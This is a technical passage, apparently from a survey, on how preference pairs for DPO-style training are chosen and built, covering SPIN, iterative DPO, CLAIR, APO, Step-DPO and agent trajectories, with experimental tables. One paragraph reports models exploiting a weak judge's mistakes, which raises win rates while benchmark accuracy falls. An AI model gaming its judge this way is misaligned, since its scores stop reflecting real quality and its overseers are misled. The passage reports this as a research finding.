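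This conflicts with the earlier finding that Qwen pairs matched the original preference data for OLMo-2-7B-SFT. The two experiments differ in the student's size, the prompts and the generating models, so it isn't clear which of these matters. *Olmo 3* used a similar pair successfully, but for reasoning, where the quality difference between a 32B and a 0.6B model may be large enough to outweigh differences in style. Curci and colleagues also note that the Olmo 3 developers found size-based and judge-based pairs to be complementary, with neither better than the other.

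Another reason for caution is that the chosen response is often no more correct than the rejected one. In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026), only 17.6% to 23.6% of pairs had one correct response and one incorrect one. In most of the others, both were wrong. When exactly one response was correct, it came from the larger model in 84.5% to 89.1% of pairs for agent tasks, but in only about 66% to 67% for reasoning tasks. The paper also describes a failure in which the chosen responses came from a 7B search model and the rejected ones from its 3B version. Training on these pairs lowered the score of Qwen3-8B, a stronger student, by 1.3 points on MuSiQue, a test of multi-step questions.

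### Best against worst, or best against moderately bad

A developer with a reward model can sample several responses to each prompt and use the highest-scoring one as the chosen response. Rejecting the lowest-scoring one gives the widest gap in reward. Pan and colleagues report that Khaki and colleagues (2024) compared this with rejecting one of the other responses at random, and that the two methods gave similar results on several tasks.

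Pan and colleagues suggest that drawing more samples helps mainly because it improves the chosen response. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of four samples is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of sixteen is 1.77 above it. The worst sample is on average just as far below the mean. With sixteen samples, best-over-worst pairs have an average gap of 3.5 standard deviations, compared with 1.9 for best-over-random pairs. Both kinds of pair use the same chosen responses, so if chosen quality matters most, training on either should work about equally well.

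In their own UltraFeedback runs, however, pairing the best response with the worst did better than pairing it with any other rejected response, both on AlpacaEval 2 and on the average of the other four benchmarks. The advantage on AlpacaEval 2 was only 2 to 3 points, but it takes no extra work if the developer has already scored all the responses.

However, Pan and colleagues cite studies by Pattnaik and colleagues (2024) and Xiao and colleagues (2025) that found moderate gaps in quality between the chosen and rejected responses beneficial. The squeezing effect may be one reason, since the worst of many samples may be a response that the model would almost never write.

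### Which pairs are worth keeping

Developers can also choose among finished pairs, and several studies suggest keeping those with a wide score gap. In *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025), a model judge scored how well responses followed a list of instructions. Models were then trained on three sets of 5,000 pairs, with gaps of one point, two points, and three or more. Those trained on wider gaps consistently did better. The paper attributes this to the judge's mistakes, which are less likely to reverse the order of two responses when their scores are far apart.

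Lee and colleagues found that wide gaps between chosen and rejected responses can also reduce the amount of training data needed. They scored reasoning on five qualities, such as whether the steps follow from each other and whether the calculations are right, and kept the pairs with the largest gap in each. Training on 5,000 such pairs matched or beat training on all 16,500. Selecting for coherent steps worked most consistently. Even 1,000 pairs raised scores by up to 2.3 points on hard mathematics problems. All the pairs came from the same two models, so the improvement came from selecting better pairs rather than changing the source of the responses. But in pairs with a large gap, the chosen response is probably also better than average, so this doesn't show that the gap itself caused the improvement.

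*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) recommends almost the opposite, keeping pairs with a small gap. This gap is the implicit reward margin under a model trained with DPO, not the quality gap according to a judge. When it is small, the model barely separates the preferred response from the rejected one, so it can still learn from the pair.

The two gaps can therefore be used together. A pair with a large gap according to the judge and a small implicit gap has a clear label that the model hasn't learnt yet. If both gaps are small, the small implicit gap may be appropriate, because the two responses may be equally good or the label may be wrong. The implicit gap takes more work to compute, since it needs a model that has already had some DPO training.

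## Which model writes the responses

Two preference pairs with the same quality gap can train a model differently, depending on which model wrote the responses. A pair corrects a real mistake if the model being trained would often give the rejected answer itself, but a rejected answer from another model may contain a mistake that the model being trained never makes.

Developers commonly build pairs in one of four ways:

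| Chosen response from | Rejected response from | What the pair teaches the model to avoid | Would the model have written it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other models | Other models | Other models' mistakes | Sometimes |
| The model itself | The model itself | The worse of its own answers, according to a judge | Yes |
| A fixed set of good answers | The model itself | Whatever it does differently from the good answers | Yes |
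| The model itself | A weaker model | Whatever the weaker model does more often | Less often |

The "yes" entries hold only when the model has just written the responses. Training changes the model, so on-policy pairs gradually become off-policy ones.

### Pairs from other models

Public datasets such as UltraFeedback are off-policy for almost every model that trains on them. They are easy to reuse and can contain better answers than the model could write. But many of the rejected responses may already be very improbable under the model, and lowering their probability further causes squeezing.

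*CroCo* (2026) compares on-policy and off-policy pairs for multilingual models. EuroLLM-9B did better in 10 of 14 settings after training on its own responses. When the same pipeline used responses from aya-3B, the gains were at most 1.7 points, and scores often stayed flat or fell slightly. *CroCo* concludes that the gain depends on which model wrote the responses, not on their quality. But the swap may have changed both, because aya-3B is much smaller and may write worse responses.

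The two responses in an on-policy pair come from the same model and are often very similar, which makes harmful likelihood displacement more likely, as in the refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues.

### SPIN: a good answer against the model's own

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) uses on-policy rejected responses but needs no judge. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024) starts with a model that has already gone through SFT on a set of good answers, where more SFT on the same answers would do little or even make it worse. Each round has three steps:

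1. The current model writes a response to every prompt in the SFT dataset.
2. The dataset's answer becomes the chosen response and the model's own becomes the rejected one.
3. The model trains on these pairs, with its previous version as the reference model.

The new model then writes the rejected responses for the next round. With the logistic penalty, SPIN and DPO have the same loss, although the paper calls them fundamentally different. The methods differ in where the pairs come from and in SPIN's repeated rounds.

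In one example, the prompt asks how most commuters in Southampton travel. The dataset's answer suggests buses and includes a disclaimer about having no current data. The SFT model gave exact percentages for cars, public transport, cycling and walking, which it may have made up. After one round of SPIN, the model's answer had a similar disclaimer and no percentages. Here the rejected response contained a mistake the model was actually making. But SPIN also rejects the model's answer when it is better than the dataset's, because it doesn't compare their quality.

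The dataset therefore sets the target, and the paper proves that SPIN reaches its optimum only when the model's responses have the same distribution as the dataset's. Training may still not get there, as the density-ratio formula shows. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, which the model writes equally often, and the first makes up 60% of the dataset's answers. With β = 1, training one round to its optimum raises the first answer's share of the model's responses to exactly 60%. With β = 0.1, the share rises to 98%, then falls to almost zero if the next round is also trained to its optimum. Real training stops well before each round's optimum, which probably prevents these swings.

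In *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) identify a different problem: the contrast between the model's responses and the dataset's fades as they become more similar. If the two responses in a pair are identical, the loss is log 2 for every policy, so every policy is optimal. Long responses will rarely match word for word, however. If only the distributions match, the loss is lowest when the policy does not change. With a finite dataset, the model could still fit noise, because the labels would be effectively random.

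Their remedy, T-SPIN, adds a response y₀ from the model as it was before the first round. With y for the dataset's answer, y′ for the current model's, and positive constants a and w, the loss with the logistic penalty is

loss = −log σ( a · log π(y|x) − a · log π(y′|x) ) − w · log σ( a · log π(y′|x) − a · log π(y₀|x) )

The second term still provides a signal when y and y′ are hard to tell apart. It assumes that the current model writes better answers than the original one, so if the model's answers got worse, the term would reinforce the decline. T-SPIN also drops the reference model, because under SPIN the dataset's answers had higher implicit rewards but lower log-probabilities than the model's own answers. Wang and colleagues tested T-SPIN on two 7-billion-parameter models with up to 50,000 dataset answers. When trained on a quarter of the answers, T-SPIN matched or beat SFT trained on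 all of them.

### When the negatives are always fresh

SPIN keeps the rejected responses fixed during each round. Pan and colleagues analyse the case where the model writes new ones at every training step, while the chosen responses still come from a fixed source. They prove that DPO is then almost the same as SFT on the chosen responses when β is small.

The proof starts from the DPO gradient, in which each pair has the weight σ(−margin). Near a margin of zero, that weight is close to a straight line:

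σ(−margin) ≈ ½ − margin/4

The constant ½ pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down with equal weight. But the rejected response is a random sample from the policy, and the average of ∇log π(y|x) over a policy's own samples is always zero because the probabilities sum to one. Rejected responses therefore affect individual updates but cancel out on average, leaving only the push towards the chosen responses, which is the SFT gradient.

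The margin/4 part contains the rejected response's implicit reward, which is β times its log-ratio. The average log-ratio of the policy's own samples is its KL divergence from the reference model, so this part gives the gradient of a KL penalty. A further term only adjusts the strength of the push on the chosen responses, and disappears as β shrinks. The result is

gradient ≈ (β/2) · ∇[ SFT loss on the chosen responses + (β/2) · KL(π ‖ π_ref) ]

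With β = 0.1, the KL penalty has a weight of 0.05 relative to the SFT loss. The approximation is accurate only when the margins are small, and a small β doesn't ensure that. At a margin of 0.5, the linear approximation gives a weight of 0.375, close to the true value of 0.378. At a margin of 2, which takes a log-ratio difference of 20 at this β, it gives zero, while the true value is 0.119.

Sampling the rejected responses from the current policy also changes where training ends. When they come from the frozen reference model, a small β puts the optimum well past the chosen distribution. With samples from the current policy, the approximate loss is lowest slightly short of that distribution, on the reference model's side, because the samples start to resemble the chosen responses as the policy approaches them, and the loss stops pushing the policy further. The argument that chosen responses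 limit DPO is therefore much stronger when the rejected responses come from the current policy than when the dataset is fixed.

To test the theorem, Pan and colleagues trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on the best responses to their UltraFeedback prompts, using either SFT or DPO. For DPO, the rejected responses were the model's own current ones. The DPO model had a length-controlled win rate of 37.6% on AlpacaEval 2, and the SFT model had 35.8%. On Open Assistant 2, the rates were 19.0% and 18.7%. The two models differed by less than one point on each of the other four benchmarks. The theorem predicts similar scores, but they don't prove that the two models learnt the same things.

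The same experiments suggest that a model can learn more from rejected responses from other sources than from its own. DPO on the fixed best-over-worst pairs had a slightly lower AlpacaEval 2 win rate (36.5%), but it averaged 71.2 on the other four benchmarks, compared with 68.6 for DPO with fresh negatives and 68.1 for SFT. The worst responses apparently contained information about quality that random samples from the model lacked.

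### The model's own answer against a weaker model's

Geng and colleagues tested the reverse of SPIN, using the model's own answers as the chosen responses. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 50,000 prompts from the Tülu 3 SFT data by greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at every step. The rejected responses came from the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The training data therefore contained no chosen response better than what the 8B model could already write.

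| Training for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Average over 8 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 63.9 |
| DPO, own answers over the 3B model's | 64.3 |
| DPO, the 3B model's answers over its own | 63.2 |
| SFT on its own answers | 62.7 |

The gain was only 0.4 points, but scores rose on seven of the eight benchmarks, and reversing the pairs turned the gain into a loss. The improvement therefore depended on which response the model learned to prefer, not on preference training in general. Geng and colleagues suggest that SFT did harm because the model overfitted to its own outputs.

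This is consistent with the theorem about fresh negatives, where the rejected responses come from the policy and their pushes cancel on average. If the chosen responses are random samples from the policy instead, their pushes cancel at the start of training, leaving only the push away from the weaker model's answers. In both cases, the information comes from the response the policy didn't write. This experiment uses greedy answers rather than random samples, so the cancellation is only approximate.

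The density-ratio formula gives the target if each model samples its answers independently:

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · ( π_ref(y|x) / π_weak(y|x) )^(1/β)

In the earlier example, the reference model writes answers rated 10, 5 and 0 with probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). If the weaker model writes them with probabilities (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) and β is 1, the target is about (0.676, 0.243, 0.081), and the average rating rises from 6.5 to 8.0. The policy becomes less like the weaker model in every respect in which they differ, including those unrelated to quality.

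### Iterative and online DPO

When a model writes both responses, someone or something has to judge them. Iterative DPO does this in repeated rounds:

1. **Sample.** The current model writes several responses to each prompt.
2. **Judge.** A reward model, a language model or a person scores or compares them.
3. **Pair.** The developer picks a better and a worse response, often the best and the worst.
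4. **Train.** The model trains on the pairs with the DPO loss.
5. **Repeat.** The updated model writes the next set of responses.

Online DPO follows the same steps in a much shorter cycle, sometimes with a single batch of prompts per update. People use the two names loosely. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) points out that many of these methods are only partly online, because they collect data in batches after each model update.

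The developer also has to choose the reference model. Keeping the original one limits how far the policy can drift over the whole run, while replacing it after each round, as SPIN does, limits only the drift within a round.

The main argument for repeating the cycle is that it improves coverage. Suppose the model writes an excellent answer once in a thousand attempts. Eight samples will include one for only 0.8% of prompts, so the judge can rarely choose one. If the first round raises the rate to one in a hundred, that share rises to 7.7% in the second round. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* proves a lower bound on the data needed by any method that samples only from the starting model, and finds an exponential gap in overhead between such methods and on-policy DPO. The bound doesn't apply to datasets that include better answers from other models,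 because those answers can supply coverage the starting model lacks.

### Is on-policy data always better?

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, trained three models for two rounds of DPO with every combination of on-policy and off-policy pairs. The off-policy responses came from UltraFeedback, and the preference model PairRM labelled all the pairs. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

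| First round | Second round | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr 7B (SFT) | Phi-2 2.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Off-policy | None | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| On-policy | None | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Off-policy | Off-policy | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Off-policy | On-policy | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| On-policy | Off-policy | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| On-policy | On-policy | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

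On-policy pairs were better for Llama-3 in every comparison. Zephyr reached 33.3% when trained on off-policy pairs and then on-policy ones, but only 22.2% in the opposite order. Phi-2 barely improved with either kind, and the differences between its results are too small to mean much.

Sun and colleagues explain this with two stages of training. In the first, which they call preference injection, the model rarely writes good answers, so it needs diverse examples from elsewhere. In the second, preference fine-tuning, it benefits more from high-quality responses, which it can now write itself. On this account, Llama-3 began in the second stage, Zephyr entered it after one round of off-policy training, and Phi-2 never reached it.

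They also offer a test for deciding which pairs to use next. For each prompt, the preference model compares the model's two responses with the dataset's two. If the dataset's responses win more often, the next round should use off-policy pairs. Before training, Llama-3's own responses won 62% of comparisons, Zephyr's 40% and Phi-2's 23%. After off-policy training, Zephyr's share rose to 66%, and on-policy pairs did become the better choice for it.

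The test failed for Zephyr after a round of on-policy training. Its responses won 58% of comparisons, but off-policy pairs then raised its AlpacaEval 2 win rate by 8.5 points, compared with 5.5 for on-policy pairs. After correcting for length, Sun and colleagues found that the on-policy responses lost slightly more often than they won, which suggests that the test depends heavily on the judge.

The quality of the responses does not by itself explain the results of the test. To separate quality from who wrote the responses, Sun and colleagues trained Zephyr on responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which were better than UltraFeedback's but less diverse. Starting from the SFT model, these pairs raised the win rate by only 5.4 points, about as much as on-policy pairs did and far less than the 12.7 points from UltraFeedback. After a round of training on UltraFeedback, the Llama-3 pairs added 8.6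 points and on-policy pairs added 12.5.

So better answers weren't enough at the start, and much of the later benefit didn't require Zephyr to write the responses. The evidence for diversity is less clear because UltraFeedback's responses come from many models, so its pairs may also have had wider quality gaps than pairs from Llama-3 alone.

Two more models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B, did better with off-policy pairs throughout, as the test predicted, but no win rate in those runs exceeded 10%. Replacing DPO with SLiC-HF gave mostly similar results, except that Llama-3's win rate fell from 28.9% to 12.7% when on-policy training followed off-policy training. Under DPO, the same sequence had raised it to 40.6%.

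### Adding a few on-policy pairs

Developers can also mix the two kinds of data in a single round. Pan and colleagues picked 10% or 20% of their UltraFeedback prompts and had Tülu-3-8B-SFT write eight responses to each before DPO began. A reward model compared the best of the eight with the original chosen response. If the model's response scored higher, it became the new chosen response and the original became the rejected one. Otherwise, the model's response replaced the original rejected one.

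With the best tier of chosen responses, the AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4% with 10% on-policy data and to 39.2% with 20%. With low-quality chosen responses, it rose from 25.8% to 27.7% with 10% on-policy data and to 27.4% with 20%. Pan and colleagues conclude that on-policy data amplifies the benefit of good chosen responses but can't make up for bad ones.

The gain with low-quality responses may be even smaller than it looks. The baseline's scores match the runs with low-tier chosen responses, but the average reward listed beside them is the medium tier's, and that tier had a win rate of 26.7% without any on-policy data. With the best tier, 10% on-policy data raised the GSM8K score from 80.8 to 82.2 but lowered the TruthfulQA score from 58.6 to 56.7.

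The large gain from the best tier is compatible with the theorem that fresh negatives add almost nothing to imitation. The theorem requires random samples from the current policy, and these responses were the best of eight samples from the starting model. When such a response is the rejected one, the model learns to prefer an excellent answer to its own best attempt. This contrast is narrower and more relevant than a comparison with a bad answer from another model.

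### Choosing which pairs to label

Online DPO produces far more pairs than a developer can label, so active preference learning tries to pick the most informative ones. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared one such method with random selection, using the same number of labels for each. The active method first picked the prompts to which the model's responses were least predictable, then the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward.

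The experiments used four models with at most 7 billion parameters, 10,000 examples for each of three tasks (harmlessness, helpfulness and following instructions), and judges ranging from a small DeBERTa reward model to GPT-5. They measured how often the judge preferred the trained model's answers to the SFT model's, and how the trained model's accuracy changed on seven standard benchmarks.

The active method had no consistent advantage. With Qwen3-1.7B and a strong open reward model as the judge, both methods had win rates of about 50% to 60%, with no significant difference. The active method also took about 20 times as long per cycle of labelling and updating. Oh and colleagues suggest that random samples from a capable model are already varied and relevant enough to learn from.

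The choice of judge mattered more. With DeBERTa as the judge, some models reached win rates above 90% while their benchmark accuracy fell by more than 10 points. Fresh samples keep the data on-policy, but they also give the model repeated chances to exploit a weak judge's mistakes.

The active method did make training more stable for Gemma-2B on harmlessness, though it didn't meaningfully raise win rates. Random selection lowered the model's benchmark accuracy by an average of 9.6 points with one judge and 12.4 with another, and the results varied enormously because some runs collapsed. With the active method, accuracy stayed within half a point of its starting value on average.

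These results cover only one way of selecting pairs, and it may not be a good one. DPO gives little weight to a pair with a large implicit reward gap unless the judge's label contradicts the implicit reward ranking, and in that case the label may be wrong.

*Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) uses a different rule for tasks such as writing product reviews in a user's style. It samples a pool of responses from the starting model once, scores them, and picks the pair with the largest value of

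σ(−margin) · (score of the chosen response − score of the rejected one)

where the margin is an estimate. A pair with a score gap of 0.6 and a margin of 2 gets 0.07, while a pair with half that gap and a margin of zero gets 0.15. The rule therefore weighs the quality gap against the implicit reward margin. It needs a score for every response in the pool before it can choose, so it saves training on uninformative pairs but doesn't reduce the cost of judging.

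## Edited pairs and pairs at a single step

Two answers to the same prompt usually differ in many ways. One may be more accurate but also longer, friendlier and organised differently, and the DPO loss doesn't separate the difference that led to the preference from the others. Developers can reduce this problem by editing one answer to produce the other, or by using two solutions that share their opening steps and diverge only where one makes a mistake. But training on very similar responses can cause harmful likelihood displacement.

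### CLAIR: revising the model's own answer

*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions (CLAIR). The model being trained answers a prompt, and its answer becomes the rejected response. A stronger model then edits the answer to make it clearer, more correct and more engaging, while changing as little as possible. The edited version becomes the chosen response without a judge checking that it is better.

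In one example, a user asks about a table of five restaurants, three of them in Paris. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote at one point that two were in Paris. GPT-4 Turbo corrected the number and kept the response's outline, but also removed a closing question to the user and added a remark about Paris as a culinary capital. A model trained on even a careful edit can therefore learn other changes along with the correction.

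D'Oosterlinck and colleagues made four datasets from the same 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts to compare CLAIR with other ways of building pairs. Token overlap is the number of distinct tokens that appear in both responses divided by the number that appear in at least one.

| Pairs | Chosen response | Rejected response | Token overlap | Character edits between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | GPT-4 Turbo's revision | Llama's answer | 43% | 1,108 |
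| On-policy, judged | Better of two Llama answers | The worse one | 39% | 1,258 |
| Off-policy, judged | Better of two answers by other models | The worse one | 18% | 1,203 |
| Stronger preferred | GPT-4 Turbo's own new answer | Llama's answer | 24% | 1,607 |

CLAIR's paired responses are the most alike, but two ordinary samples from Llama are almost as similar. CLAIR's revisions also average more than 1,100 character edits, which is a lot for a minimal revision.

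### APO: should the chosen response become more probable?

A preference label ranks two responses without measuring how good either one is. Suppose a model usually writes answers worth 9 out of 10, and it is trained on a pair where the chosen response is an 8 and the rejected one is a 6. The label is correct, but making the 8 more probable could make the model's answers worse. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues estimate that about 80% of the chosen responses in UltraFeedback came from models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

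Their Anchored Preference Optimization (APO) losses let the developer decide which way the chosen response should move. With s for the implicit reward, the two versions are

APO-zero loss = −σ(s⁺) + σ(s⁻)

APO-down loss = σ(s⁺) − σ(s⁺ − s⁻)

APO-zero pushes the chosen response's probability up and the rejected one's down. Apart from a constant, its loss is KTO's applied to a pair, with equal weights and the reference point z₀ fixed at zero, so its pushes in the running example match KTO's.

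APO-down pushes down the rejected response and, to a lesser extent, the chosen one. At the start of training, the push on the chosen response is zero. Once the rejected response has lost probability, the loss also pushes the chosen one down, until its log-ratio has fallen half as far as the rejected one's. In the running example, with log-ratios of +2 and −3 and β = 0.1, APO-down pushes the chosen response down with weight 0.013 and the rejected one with weight 0.235.

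The rule is to use APO-zero for a dataset whose chosen responses are better than what the model already writes, and APO-down for one whose chosen responses are worse. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest that one could instead use a reward model to choose the loss for each pair.

### The 2024 comparison

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for 18 passes through each dataset and tested it after every pass on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. The table gives the gain in percentage points at the best of the 18 checkpoints, first on the June 2024 version of the test and then on the August version. Before this training, the model scored 41.45% on the June version and 40.5% on the August version.

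| Pairs | SFT on chosen | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | 0.65 / 2.70 | 0.55 / 5.05 | 7.65 / 5.95 | −1.05 / −1.20 |
| On-policy, judged | 0.65 / 4.20 | 4.00 / 5.20 | 4.65 / 5.35 | 3.65 / 4.25 |
| Off-policy, judged | −1.95 / 2.85 | 1.10 / 4.30 | 0.80 / 4.65 | 2.70 / 4.80 |
| Stronger preferred | 2.45 / 5.05 | −5.00 / −3.10 | −1.70 / −4.85 | −6.50 / 1.65 |

CLAIR with APO-zero had the largest gain on both versions. But with plain DPO, CLAIR gained only 0.55 points on the June version, compared with 4.00 for judged on-policy pairs, so its advantage depended on the loss.

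Choosing the best of 18 checkpoints by their scores on the test itself inflates every figure. Averaged over all checkpoints, CLAIR with APO-zero gained 2.93 and 4.39 points, still the highest averages in the study. On AlpacaEval 2, on-policy pairs with APO-down gained 7.63 points, compared with 5.08 for CLAIR with APO-zero.

The best evidence for editing is the comparison between CLAIR and the "stronger preferred" pairs. In both datasets, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen responses and Llama the rejected ones. GPT-4 Turbo's new answers worked better for SFT than its revisions, but DPO and APO-zero did worse with them on both versions of the test, so the quality of the chosen responses can't explain CLAIR's lead. More likely, the new answers differed from Llama's in many irrelevant ways, and the model learned those differences during contrastive training.

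The rule for choosing between the APO losses has weaker support, and the evidence all comes from one model. The rule clearly worked for CLAIR. On the off-policy pairs, APO-down was ahead by 1.9 points on the June version but by only 0.15 on the August version. For on-policy pairs, where the rule recommends APO-zero, APO-down averaged higher across checkpoints on both versions. For the stronger preferred pairs, the order of the two losses reversed between the June and August versions.

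### Pairing whole solutions by final answer

For mathematics, a program can label solutions by checking the final answer. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) had Llama-2-70B-chat write 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 GSM8K training problems. They paired solutions that reached the right answer with ones that didn't, making ten pairs per problem. The model trained on these pairs then wrote new solutions for the next round and served as that round's reference model.

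The loss is DPO plus an imitation term on the chosen solution. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 55.6% to 73.1% after one round and 81.6% after four. Doubling the number of pairs in the first round gave only 74.8%, while a second round gave 78.0%, so new solutions from the updated model were more useful than extra pairs from the old one.

The imitation term made a large difference. Without it, DPO on the first round's pairs reached only 61.8%, below the 65.2% from SFT on the chosen solutions. Adding the term also made the probability of the chosen solutions rise during training instead of fall.

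Pang and colleagues divide the imitation term by the solution's length, which makes it quite weak. For a 200-token solution, the term adds 1/200 = 0.005 to the coefficient on the chosen solution's gradient, while DPO's coefficient starts at 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The two are equal only once DPO's weight on the pair has fallen from 0.5 to 0.05, so a small but steady upward push on the chosen solution's probability was apparently enough.

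The term doesn't always help. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) reports that adding it to iterative DPO lowered performance, and suggests that the term contributed to a collapse in the model's output distribution. The strongest model there had first gone through three passes of SFT, but this may not explain the different result, since Pang and colleagues got the same first-round score whether or not they ran SFT on the chosen solutions first.

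### Which tokens get the blame?

A solution with a wrong final answer can contain mostly correct work. Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024) argue in *Step-DPO* that the first mistake often comes midway, so rejecting the whole solution also penalises the correct steps before it.

Suppose Ana buys 4 pens at 3 dollars each, pays with 20 dollars and spends half of her change on a notebook. How much does she have left? Two samples from a model might be:

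- **Correct:** 4 × 3 = 12. 20 − 12 = 8. Half of 8 is 4.
- **Wrong:** 3 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 12. 20 − 12 = 6. Half of 6 is 3.

If each word, number and sign is one token, the wrong solution has 19 tokens.

| Part of the wrong solution | Tokens | Is it a mistake? | Whole-solution pair | Step-DPO pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 12 | 9 | No | Pushed down | Context only |
| 20 − 12 = | 4 | No | Pushed down | Cancels |
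| 6 | 1 | Yes | Pushed down | Pushed down |
| Half of 6 is 3 | 5 | No, given the 6 | Pushed down | Left out |

DPO on the whole solutions gives all 19 tokens of the rejected solution the same downward weight, although only one contains the mistake. The last five tokens correctly halve the wrong number, so lowering their probability discourages sound arithmetic. Training on this pair also favors multiplication over repeated addition, even though both give 12.

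If repeated addition is equally common in correct and incorrect solutions, the updates that encourage it and those that discourage it roughly cancel over many pairs. But if it is more common in incorrect solutions, the model learns to avoid it, even when it never causes a mistake.

Step-DPO uses the correct opening as context. After "3 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 12", the chosen step is "20 − 12 = 8" and the rejected step is "20 − 12 = 6". The loss is ordinary DPO on these two steps. Their first four tokens are the same and follow the same text, so the log-probabilities of those tokens are equal and cancel. The loss therefore acts directly only on the 8 and the 6.

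Identical opening text also cancels in a whole-solution pair, but only up to the first difference. After that, even identical sentences no longer cancel exactly, because they follow different text.

### Building and testing Step-DPO pairs

Lai and colleagues built their pairs in three stages:

1. The model solves problems in numbered steps, and the developer keeps the solutions with wrong final answers.
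2. GPT-4 or a person checks each solution until the first wrong step, which becomes the rejected response.
3. The model continues several times from the last correct step, to produce a correct next step for the chosen response.

Step-DPO found that the model's own corrections worked better than ones written by GPT-4 or people, and suggests that the others were too unlike the model's usual output. It reports that training on about 10,000 pairs for fewer than 500 steps raised MATH scores by nearly 3 points for models with more than 70 billion parameters.

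*Full-Step-DPO* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) later compared the methods on four smaller models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and found less benefit. The table gives accuracy on MATH.

| Starting model | No preference training | DPO | Step-DPO | Full-Step-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 28.2 | 24.8 | 28.9 | 30.5 |
| Llama-3-8B-SFT | 32.6 | 23.4 | 31.8 | 35.0 |
| DeepSeekMath-Base-SFT | 51.7 | 51.7 | 52.9 | 53.2 |
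| Qwen2-7B-SFT | 53.9 | 20.0 | 54.9 | 55.4 |

Step-DPO changed MATH and GSM8K scores by between −0.8 and +1.9 points, while DPO on whole solutions badly damaged some models. For example, it lowered Qwen2's GSM8K score from 88.3% to 27.3%. The main benefit of step pairs here was avoiding this damage. But the DPO baseline had no imitation term, so the test doesn't show whether step pairs beat Pang and colleagues' recipe.

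Full-Step-DPO, proposed by Xu and colleagues, again compares whole solutions but weights their steps. A reward model scores each step between 0 and 1, and a softmax turns the scores into weights, so that low-scoring steps in a rejected solution get the largest downward push. If the three steps of Ana's wrong solution scored 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2, their weights would be 0.26, 0.37 and 0.37 at the setting used in the experiments, so the correct first step would still get about a quarter of the penalty.

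The weights within a solution also sum to one, so a solution with many steps no longer gets more total weight than one with few. This may account for some of the improvement over DPO, because the scores change the weights only modestly.

*GPO* (2025) analyzes theoretically what a model learns from pairs with a shared prefix. The analysis assumes that both next steps are sampled from the reference model and that the preference between them depends on each step's advantage, which is how much better the expected outcome is after that step than after an average one. DPO's optimum then has its usual form, with the advantage as the reward, so the model learns which step is more likely to lead to a good outcome. *GPO* reports that its method, which trains on critical steps, scored 1.1 to 6.7 points higher than DPO across all seven of its comparisons.

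### Pairs for strategies

Pairs can also mix differences in method with differences in how well the model carries the method out. A careful solution by a poor method may beat a careless one by a good method, and the model then learns to prefer the poor method. Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026), in *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, try to separate the two.

CU-DPO prompts models to solve each of 450 problems in eight ways, such as working backwards or numerically, and a judge model scores each solution from 0 to 1. The first phase of training pairs the best-scoring solution with each of the other seven, to teach the model which strategy suits the problem. The second phase is meant to hold the strategy fixed and teach the model to prefer repaired solutions to the originals. This phase is similar to CLAIR, except that the model repairs its own solutions instead of relying on a stronger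 editor.

The results below are for an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, as percentages of problems solved.

| Training | DeepMath | HARDMath2 | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.2 | 42.1 | 38.5 |
| Step-DPO | 66.8 | 44.3 | 40.1 |
| CU-DPO | 69.8 | 48.7 | 44.2 |
| CU-DPO, then Step-DPO | 71.9 | 51.2 | 46.3 |

Each test has 150 problems, so a single score has a sampling error of about four points. But CU-DPO beat Step-DPO on all three tests for all seven models, so the gains are unlikely to be due to chance.

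The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of pairing by strategy, because CU-DPO also adds graded scores, repaired solutions and a second phase of training. It is also unclear how consistently the second phase paired solutions that use the same strategy. Mohsin and colleagues say its pairs share a strategy, but their appendix lists many pairs that compare different strategies, and only 26% of the pairs include a repaired solution.

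### Pairs for agents

An agent's record of a task, or trajectory, can include many searches and other tool calls. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *OffSeeker*, used DPO on complete trajectories to train an 8-billion-parameter research agent. After SFT, the agent attempted each task several times, and a language model scored the attempts. The researchers paired each of the two best attempts with each of the two worst, which produced about 21,000 pairs after filtering.

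Adding DPO raised the agent's scores on all six benchmarks, by 1.0 to 3.9 points. The largest gain was on GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks, where the score rose from 47.6% to 51.5%. Zhou and colleagues compared the result with SFT alone, so the gains show that preference training helped but don't show whether complete trajectories were the best unit to pair.

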